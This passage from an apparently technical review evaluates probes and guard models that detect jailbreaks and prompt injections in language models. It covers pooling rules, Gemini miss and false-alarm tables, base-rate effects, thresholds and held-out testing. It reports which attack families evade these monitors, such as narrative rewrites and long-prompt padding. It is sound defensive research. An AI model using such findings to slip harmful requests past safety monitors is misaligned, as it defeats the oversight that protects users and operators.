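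*r*(*t*) = [Σⱼ exp(*q* · *yⱼ*)(*v* · *yⱼ*)] / [Σⱼ exp(*q* · *yⱼ*)], for *j* = *t* − 9 to *t*

*s* = maxₜ *r*(*t*)

Consider a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 990 of them harmless code and ten a request for an attack tool. Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each token in the request scores 4, and the probe flags any total above 0. The mean is:

*s* = (990 × (−1) + 10 × 4) / 1,000 = −0.95

The mean probe misses the request, but would catch it in a prompt with only ten harmless tokens, where the mean is 1.5. The maximum is 4 in both prompts.

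An attention probe can also miss the request. Suppose *q* · *y* is 3 for tokens in the request and 0 elsewhere. Each token in the request has e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of a harmless one, but there are 99 times as many harmless tokens. The weighted average is about −0.16, compared with 2.45 for the same request in a prompt of 100 tokens. The probe therefore detects the request in the short prompt but misses it in the long one, because the harmless tokens have more total weight.

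Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness. In a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens, one token might score 4 by mistake, perhaps because it belongs to a word like "exploit" in a comment. The table compares the two prompts, with equal weights inside the rolling window for simplicity:

| Pooling rule | Prompt with a ten-token harmful request | Harmless prompt with one misleading token |
|---|---|---|
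| Mean | −0.95 | −0.995 |
| Moving average | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Attention | −0.16 | −0.90 |
| MultiMax (one head) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rolling window | 4.0 | −0.5 |

Only the rolling window classifies both prompts correctly. It can still fail if the attention weights strongly favour the misleading token, because that token then dominates its window's score. With the weights from the attention example, that score would be 2.45.

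Using the maximum token score also makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a 20-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.002% of the time. A prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of the long ones in the Gemini tests, would cause one 59% of the time.

He et al. attribute many false alarms to rules that depend on a few high-scoring tokens. Their method takes the unweighted average of token scores in each 16-token window, then averages the eight highest window scores. Training also penalises uneven scores across the suspicious parts of harmless conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, they report a 35.55% improvement in recall over strong probes on dangerous biology and chemistry topics.

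A single token belongs to 16 overlapping windows and could raise the scores of all eight of the highest-scoring ones, so the method does not strictly require evidence from several places. Averaging over 16 tokens still weakens that token's effect. The gains were largest on technical conversations, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. On general conversations of about 300 tokens, He and colleagues' method beat the probe they started from by at most about 1 percentage point, and another probe sometimes did slightly better.

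### The Gemini comparison

Kramár and colleagues tested the pooling rules on their cyberattack data. They had trained one probe on very long prompts but none on known jailbreaks or narrative rewrites.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each classifier missed. "MultiMax scoring" means the team trained the probe with another rule and switched to MultiMax afterwards. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, designed one probe. The last row is a language model instructed to judge each prompt.

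| Classifier | Short attacks | Attacks in long prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Narrative rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Moving-average linear | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention, MultiMax scoring | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
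| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax scoring | 8.1% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The mean probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, as expected from the worked example. It also missed 70% of known jailbreaks, perhaps because many of them surround the request with other text. Changing only the pooling rule, from a mean to a moving average, reduced these miss rates to 2% and 3%. The attention probe handled known jailbreaks well but missed 88% of attacks in long prompts.

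Judged by misses alone, the attention probe with MultiMax scoring looks best by a wide margin. The false positive rates show why the team did not choose it:

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | Short hard negatives | Long coding prompts | Multi-turn hard negatives | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Moving-average linear | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.6% |
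| Attention | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention, MultiMax scoring | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 21.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax scoring | 0.5% | 12.8% | 1.9% | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
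| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.0% |

With MultiMax scoring, the attention probe flagged 44% of long harmless coding prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The moving average also flagged many harmless conversations. Even if a product stopped every attack, it would be unusable if it blocked this many legitimate requests from programmers.

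The selected rolling attention probe avoided most of these errors. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and 2.4% of known jailbreaks, and flagged about 1% of long coding prompts. It still missed 42% of narrative rewrites. The same kind of probe with MultiMax scoring missed 23%, but the team preferred the original because its results were less uncertain.

The attention probe trained on both short and long prompts had the lowest weighted error of any probe. Training it took 22 times the resources because the hidden states for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to load them in pieces. The rolling attention and AlphaEvolve probes came close to the same error after training on short prompts alone. An operator with long prompts can therefore get most of the benefit of long-prompt training by using a better pooling rule instead.

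The weighted error depends heavily on the weight given to each type of mistake. Kramár and colleagues say they weighted false positives on ordinary traffic by 50, misses by 5 and false positives on hard negatives by 2, but the errors they report match a weight of 2 for misses. With a weight of 5 for misses, the mean linear probe would have an error of about 12%, worse than the moving-average probe's error of about 8%. The rolling and AlphaEvolve probes would still have much lower errors than both.

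The comparison may also be unfair to linear probes. When Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 12 other classification tasks using a Gemma model, their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while an earlier study's logistic regression reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. The same problem could have worsened the mean linear probe's results on Gemini, but it can't explain the difference between the mean and moving-average probes, which share the same weights.

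In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared similar probes on replies from Qwen2.5-32B. With the complete reply, the mean had the highest AUC, at 0.982, and the rolling window had 0.971. When the probes had to flag replies while the model was still writing, both caught about 91% of harmful replies, but the rolling window gave false alarms on only 1.7% of safe replies, compared with 8.1% for the mean and 14.5% for the last token. The best rule can therefore depend on whether the probe waits for the full reply, even on the same model.

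### Which choices matter most

For long prompts, the pooling rule should be chosen first. In the Gemini tests, changing the probe design, which includes both the classifier and the pooling rule, affected the weighted error about 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 training runs typically did. Pooling seems to account for much of this effect, because changing the pooling rule while keeping the same weights changed the two linear probes' results on long prompts and jailbreaks.

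The benefit is smaller when the training data resemble the prompts the probe will be used on. On the 12 other tasks, where the training and test data were similar, the plain attention probe did about as well as the AlphaEvolve designs and better than the rolling-window ones. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that attention did about as well as a mean in ordinary probing of a single model. An operator whose users send only short prompts has less reason to use a complicated rule.

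The results for layers, last-token probes and non-linear classifiers depend more on the model. AlignTree's non-linear part helped on Qwen but not on Gemma, and the last token worked well in many transformers but poorly in Mamba. A linear probe on a middle layer is a sensible starting point, but operators should compare a few alternatives on the model they deploy. For single-layer probes, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the hidden states to disk, which makes new designs much quicker to try.

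## How should the classifier's accuracy be measured?

Tests of probes often contain about as many harmful requests as harmless ones. In real traffic, jailbreaks are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. A useful test sets the false positive rate at a level acceptable for the product, using harmless requests like those the product receives, and measures recall for each jailbreak family at that rate.

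### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are jailbreaks. The table compares two probes with 95% recall and a classifier that never flags anything.

| Classifier | Jailbreaks flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positive rate | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.05% false positive rate | 95 | 500 | 16% | 99.95% |
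| Never flags | 0 | 0 | – | 99.99% |

The classifier that flags nothing has the highest accuracy because almost every request is harmless. The probe with a 1% false positive rate raises about 105 false alarms for each jailbreak it catches. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, but not if it triggers a refusal.

AUC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example from another field of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct, but if 0.1% are attacks, only 8.3% are.

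AUC also averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose probe A gives 90% of jailbreaks a higher score than any harmless request and the other 10% a lower score than any harmless request, so its AUC is 0.90. Probe B gives every jailbreak a higher score than 95% of harmless requests but a lower score than the remaining 5%, so its AUC is 0.95. At a 1% false positive rate, probe A catches 90% of jailbreaks and probe B catches none.

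Fomin's results show a milder form of this. The probe had an AUC of 0.912 across all the test data, which came from datasets it was not trained on. It flagged 55.6% of jailbreaks at a 3.0% false positive rate, but only 20.4% at a 0.4% false positive rate.

Comparing detectors at different false positive rates can reverse their ranking. At its default threshold, Fomin's probe flagged 71.2% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's text classifier, flagged 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. When the probe's threshold was raised so that it too flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, Prompt Guard 2 caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe.

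### Which harmless requests to use

A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless requests it was measured on. At the same threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probes flagged 0.4% of the instructions in databricks-dolly-15k, 7.6% of a more varied collection of prompts and 17.4% of emails from the company Enron. A product that summarises emails could therefore have a false positive rate over 40 times higher than the rate measured on simple instructions.

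*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals, recommends reporting recall for each family at a strict false positive limit, along with the false positive rate on traffic like the deployed product's. The rate on that traffic is necessary because a threshold chosen to give a 1% false positive rate on one set of requests may give a different rate on another.

Hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, need their own false-positive rate. They are much harder to classify than typical traffic, so this rate would overstate how often the classifier raises false alarms in use. Mixing them with ordinary prompts gives a rate that depends mainly on the proportions of the mixture.

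### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold is to fix the share of harmless requests that the system may refuse. The operator scores a large set of harmless validation requests and sets the threshold so that only this share scores above it. With 10,000 requests and a limit of 0.1%, ten score above the threshold. Because ten is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, even if live traffic has the same distribution as the validation requests. This method needs no jailbreaks, so it doesn't fit the threshold to known attacks.

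Another method assigns a weight to each kind of error and picks the threshold with the lowest total. Kramár and colleagues chose their weights of 50, 5 and 2 for this purpose. Their reported errors fit this formula:

weighted error = (50 × *O* + 5 × *M* + 2 × *N*) / 57

Here *O*, *M* and *N* are the average error rates on ordinary traffic, attacks and hard negatives. Five attack datasets share the weight of 5, and two sets of ordinary prompts share the weight of 50, so each attack dataset appears to have a weight of only 2, compared with 50 for each ordinary set.

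Under these weights, one extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic is as bad as ten extra points of misses, or 25 extra points of false positives on hard negatives. The weights apply to rates rather than numbers of requests, so the relative importance of a single miss depends on how common jailbreaks are. In the service with 100 jailbreaks per million requests, missing one more jailbreak raises the miss rate by 1 point, while 1,000 more false alarms raise the false positive rate by about 0.1 points. One missed jailbreak therefore adds as much to the weighted error as about 1,000 false alarms. If one request in 100 were a jailbreak, a miss would add only as much as about ten false alarms.

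The team originally gave misses a weight of 1, and raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. The table shows the effect on the rolling attention probe, the design they selected:

| Weight for misses | Ordinary prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 7.7% | 69.6% |
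| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

The weights also determine which classifier scores better. Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge had a lower weighted error than the probe with a weight of 5 (2.0% against 2.6%), but a higher one with a weight of 1 (1.3% against 0.9%). A single weighted score is useful for choosing a threshold, but readers who weigh the errors differently need the separate error rates.

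### Why a threshold can fail on new data

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when a shift in their values makes a threshold useless. Suppose harmless validation requests score between 0.1 and 0.4 and harmful ones between 0.6 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. In a new product, harmless requests might score between 0.55 and 0.7 and harmful ones between 0.8 and 0.95. The AUC is still 1, but the 0.5 threshold now blocks every request.

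In Fomin's tests, the best threshold for a dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Part of this variation comes from using the F1 score to compare thresholds. One of the datasets with a best threshold of 0.01 is 95% malicious, so flagging every prompt in it gives a very high F1 score. But another dataset with the same best threshold is only 37% malicious, and using the default threshold of 0.5 instead lowered its F1 by 8 points. The proportion of malicious prompts can't easily explain that loss, so the classifier's scores had probably shifted.

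This is a good reason to set the threshold on validation data that differ from the test data, as the Gemini team did. After deployment, the operator can check the share of requests that the classifier flags. A sudden rise suggests that harmless traffic has changed, since jailbreaks are too rare to affect the total much. A fall in recall is harder to notice, because missed jailbreaks produce no flags.

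### Reporting each jailbreak family separately

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* shows how misleading an average can be. The paper presents Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which uses the model's output probabilities instead of a probe. FJD adds a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt and finds the probability of the most likely first token of the reply. It also rescales the probabilities, because some models give their top first token a probability close to 1 for every prompt. FJD flags the prompt if the resulting probability is below a threshold, since this probability tends to be lower for jailbreaks.

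The table shows AUCs for FJD and a perplexity filter on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna:

| Attack | Perplexity, Llama 2 | FJD, Llama 2 | FJD, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Cipher conversations (Cipher) | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
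| Simple letter substitution | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Request split into pieces | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| One combination of hand-written tactics | 0.003 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

On Llama 2, the perplexity filter's AUC ranges from 0.003 to 0.999 across jailbreak families. An AUC near zero means that almost every jailbreak in the family has lower perplexity than almost every harmless prompt, so a filter that blocks high-perplexity prompts would block nearly all harmless prompts before it caught these jailbreaks. Blocking low-perplexity prompts would catch them but miss the letter-substitution attack. The filter's AUC averages 0.53 over 13 hand-written attacks, most of them based on role-play or direct instructions. This is close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, even though the filter separates some of these attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly and ranks others almost exactly backwards.

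FJD is much more consistent on Llama 2 than on Vicuna. Its AUC for GCG attacks is 0.999 on Llama 2 but 0.73 on Vicuna, so papers should report results by model as well as by attack family. A high AUC can also come with many false alarms. FJD has an AUC of 0.958 for AutoDAN attacks on Llama 2, but at the only threshold for which the paper gives error rates, it catches 93% of attacks and flags 12.9% of harmless prompts.

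Pooled recall also depends on how many examples each family contributes. In the Gemini test data, the selected probe misses 2.4% of the 17,108 known jailbreaks and 42.5% of the 431 narrative rewrites. Pooling the two sets gives a miss rate of about 3.4%, which almost completely hides the weakness on rewrites. Recall on the worst family matters more than the average, because an attacker who finds that narratives work will keep using them.

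### How many examples a test needs

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts with one attack and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If an attack fails in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. When no attempts succeed, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate, so 1,000 failed attempts would lower the limit to 0.3%. The same calculation applies to false positives. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless requests with no false alarms, and more requests if there are any.

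Even large studies can have small test sets for some kinds of data. The selected Gemini probe flagged 11.5% of multi-turn hard negatives, and the AlphaEvolve design flagged 6.6%. Kramár and colleagues don't list the size of this set, but all the rates they report for it are multiples of 1/61. It therefore probably contains 61 conversations, of which the selected probe flagged seven and the AlphaEvolve design flagged four. Seven false alarms are consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 22%.

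These calculations assume independent examples. The Gemini team made its 17,108 known jailbreaks by applying one list of attacks to fewer than 1,000 harmful requests, so many of them share a template or a request. They provide less information than 17,108 unrelated attacks would, so an ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow.

A probe's result is uncertain both because it varies between training runs and because the test set is limited in size. The Gemini team's error bars for probes show the variation between training runs, while those for language-model judges show the uncertainty from the size of the test set.

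### Recall and attack success rate

The attack success rate combines the detector's misses with the model's own refusals:

attack success rate = (share of attacks missed) × (share of missed attacks that get a harmful reply)

A detector with lower recall can still let fewer attacks succeed. Suppose detector A flags 90 of 100 jailbreaks and the model answers the other 10, while detector B flags 80 and the model refuses the other 20. The attack success rate is 10% with detector A and 0% with detector B. Testers therefore need to run the attacks without the detector too, and report its recall on those that succeed. Recall on all attacks is still useful, because the model's refusals may change with its next update.

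The rate also depends on the judge that grades the replies. For the Gemini team's narrative attacks, the judge compared each reply with the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as a success only if the probe missed the prompt and the reply was at least as harmful as that version's reply.

The judges used to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained to judge replies found 97.4% of the harmful ones, but only 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful, so it counted about 17% more successes than the human labelers did. Three general language models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Using the one with the lowest recall would make almost any defence look very effective, because it would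 miss more than nine in ten successful jailbreaks.

A judge's false positives matter most when a defence works well. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the most accurate judge, JADES, matched human labels on 92.3% of replies in one dataset and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless ones. If an attack succeeded 2% of the time, and a judge flagged every success but also 5.8% of the other replies, the measured success rate would be 7.7%, nearly four times the true rate. The error would probably be smaller if most of the other replies were plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

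The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### What a report on a probe should contain

Baselines, with adjustable thresholds set to the same false positive rate:

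- the model with no added defence
- a perplexity filter
- a guard model and a language model instructed to judge prompts
- a simple linear probe, if the proposed detector is more complex
- a classifier that only counts words

Figures:

- recall for each jailbreak family and each model, at one or more fixed false positive rates such as 1% and 0.1%
- the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, with a description of that traffic, and a separate rate for hard negatives
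- the data and rule used to set the threshold, and the false positive rate that the threshold then gives on new data
- the expected number of false alarms per million requests, and the share of flags that would be correct at a stated rate of attacks
- the number of examples behind each rate, a confidence interval, and the spread over repeated training runs
- results on whole datasets and jailbreak families left out of training
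- attack success rates with and without the probe, using the same judge, and that judge's precision and recall on a sample labelled by people

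## How well does it detect jailbreak families it was not trained on?

Probes usually score unfamiliar jailbreaks above most harmless requests. At a low false positive rate, however, they miss many of these jailbreaks, including almost all of those in some families. The results depend heavily on what researchers leave out of the training data.

### Five ways to hold data out

| Test | Absent from training | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
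|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | The individual test prompts | The probe works on more data of the same kind | Whether it works on anything else |
| Held-out attack method | One method, such as PAIR | Detection carries over from other methods | Whether the methods share requests, formats or sources |
| Held-out dataset | One whole dataset | Detection survives a change of source and format | If the result is bad, whether the attack, the format or the labelling caused it |
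| Held-out attack category | Every method of one broad type | Detection doesn't depend on closely related attacks | Whether the remaining categories share a source with the missing one |
| No jailbreaks | Every jailbreak | Training on plain harmful requests is enough | Whether the probe would also flag harmless requests in the same disguises |

The tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but a test can be strict in one way and lax in another. Fomin points out that TaskTracker, an earlier detector of prompt injections, was tested on held-out types of attack, but its training and test data came from the same datasets. Kadali and Papalexakis took the 200 prompts for their layer-skipping test from a public collection of jailbreaks. Their training jailbreaks came from a dataset that drew on the same collection, so the test provides little evidence about new families.

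### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Of these, 47% are malicious, a broad category that here includes prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. The main probe is a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer hidden state at the end of the user's message.

Fomin compared five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a probe on all datasets but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every dataset. Fomin merged two sets of password-extraction attempts, one small and one large, which left 17 datasets, so this test needs 17 probes.

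| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time when the test dataset was left out of training (an AUC of 0.912). The probe did no better in a partial test on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUC of 0.910. A small neural network did worse than the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUC of 0.841.

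These AUCs pool the scores of 17 different probes, so part of the drop comes from scores that shift between datasets, even where the ranking within each dataset is good. An operator using a single threshold would face the same problem. Within the six datasets that contain both classes, AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

The results vary widely by dataset. The table shows the Llama 3.1 8B probe's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. On datasets where every prompt is malicious, accuracy equals recall.

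| Dataset left out | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 100% | 42.8% |
| WildJailbreak | Role-play and similar jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 100% | 55.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 79.4% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of tools | 100% | 98.9% |
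| LLMail | Injections in emails | 100% | 71.4% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 30% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 40% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Mixed | 37% | 77.7% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 50% | 69.1% |
| Five harmless datasets | Instructions, questions and emails | 0% | 82.6% to 99.6% |

Recall differs more than twofold between AdvBench and HarmBench, although both are lists of harmful requests. Using the last token of the template instead of the end of the user's message raised recall on HarmBench to 65% but cut it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. Results also vary by model. The probe for the smallest Qwen model detected none of the InjecAgent attacks, while the Llama probe detected almost all of them.

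For six datasets, Fomin compared these figures with accuracy on new prompts from a dataset already in the training data. Accuracy on Jayavibhav fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training, while accuracy on SafeGuard fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with both labels, so the drop isn't limited to datasets with a single label.

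Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still be too easy. About 10% of the benchmark's prompts have an exact copy in another dataset. All of these prompts are harmless, so the results on harmless datasets are probably somewhat too good. Fomin also chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, which slightly favours the probes.

### Leaving out a whole category

Fomin then left out all the datasets in a category at once. Recall on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the probe was no longer trained on AdvBench when it was tested on HarmBench, or on HarmBench when it was tested on AdvBench. Accuracy fell only slightly on jailbreaks, from 70.8% to 69.8%, and on indirect injections, from 62.3% to 61.6%.

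The jailbreak result is less reassuring than it looks because the category contained only WildJailbreak and Yanismiraoui. Jayavibhav and Qualifire also include jailbreaks, and they apparently stayed in the training data. The 62.3% figure for indirect injections is also lower than the average of about 68% across the three separate datasets, so the true effect of removing that category may be larger than 0.7 points.

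### Comparison with guard models

Fomin adjusted the threshold so that the probe's false positive rate matched that of each of three other classifiers in turn. One of the three is Llama 3.1 8B itself, instructed to judge whether a prompt is safe.

| Classifier | False positive rate | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
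| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

The probe beats Llama Guard on everything except plain harmful requests, which Meta built Llama Guard to detect. On jailbreaks, the probe beats the judge by less than 3 points. The judge's results also depend on its instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with false positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%.

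Prompt Guard 2 and a small text classifier from ProtectAI both detected jailbreaks better than the probe did. ProtectAI's classifier caught 73.6% of them at a false positive rate of 4.2%, but it missed every plain harmful request. These text classifiers may have an unfair advantage, because their developers could have trained them on some of the public datasets used for testing, while the probe was never trained on the dataset it was tested on.

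Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a post about the classifier, encourages buyers of such products to ask whether they monitor a model's internal state. In a forum post, Fomin says the classifier is intended to alert customers or block conversations according to the customers' own definitions of severity. This commercial interest is a greater concern for the comparison with guard models than for the main finding, which is unfavorable to probes. The paper states that the probe outperforms all three guard models on indirect injections at matched false positive rates, but its own figures contradict this for Prompt Guard 2.

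### Do dataset shortcuts explain the drop?

Fomin's classifier identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, and with 89.1% accuracy when it used the hidden states themselves. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state *h* as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero:

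*z* = σ(*Wh* + *b*)

Here σ sets small values to zero. The version Fomin used turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a typical token. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept, such as toxic role-play, which would let them see what a classifier relies on.

Fomin trained a linear probe on these features and measured how much each weight depends on a single dataset. If *w* is the weight with all the datasets in training and *w*₋ᵢ the weight without dataset *i*, the feature's coefficient retention is:

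*r* = minᵢ (*w*₋ᵢ / *w*)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 1.9 without one dataset and to 0.06 without another. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03, so nearly all of the weight came from the second dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 22 on Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

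Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. A feature that correctly recognises attempts to steal a password would also lose its weight once nearly all the examples of that attack were gone, and the password-extraction data contributed six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, more than any other dataset. Setting the shortcuts to zero changed the average AUC only from 0.867 to 0.866, so they don't account for the drop, and Fomin does not claim that they cause it.

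Fomin tried seven remedies. All but the last used Llama 3.1 8B.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Learn features that stop a second classifier from identifying the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to their size | −1.0 |
| The same, using the square root of the size | −0.5 |
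| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second remedy, removing the 16 directions that identify datasets, is the most informative. It raised recall on LLMail by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The probe's weights also overlap with the dataset directions far more than expected by chance. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help detect attacks too, and removing those directions deletes it.

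### Predicting success for an unseen attack

Kirch and colleagues tested probes on attack methods left out of training, but these probes predict whether an attack will succeed rather than detect jailbreak attempts. They applied 35 methods to the same 300 harmful requests, so the probes could not use a request's topic to recognise the method. They compared a linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small transformer. The main versions used the last token's hidden state, averaged over all layers.

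When the training data included every jailbreak method, the probes were over 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two, Gemma and Qwen. Kirch's team then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of the training data at a time. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%. Many probes did worse than random guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, where all three types of probe transferred consistently better.

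Accuracy below chance means that patterns learned from nine methods tended to indicate the opposite for the tenth. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features, and that no universal jailbreak feature exists. When the team used non-linear probes to adjust hidden states towards refusal, harmful compliance fell about as much as it did after safety fine-tuning, which shows that the probes did find something that affects behaviour.

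The conclusion is about what makes attacks succeed. All the prompts contain harmful requests, so the experiment can't show whether they share a feature that marks them as harmful. A probe trained on harm labels could still detect a new method even if that method works for a unique reason.

The success label also makes a random split unusually easy. Suppose method A succeeds 90% of the time and method B 5% of the time. A probe that only recognises the method will predict success well on a mixture of the two. Recognising A and B doesn't help it predict which requests succeed with a new method C, so the fall in accuracy may come partly from losing this cue.

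### Training without any jailbreaks

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, call detection "zero-shot" when the training data contain only harmless prompts and plain harmful requests. Their detector, ALERT, doesn't use ordinary hidden states. It uses two sets of numbers from inside the feed-forward step of the model's fourth layer. For an input *x*, that step computes:

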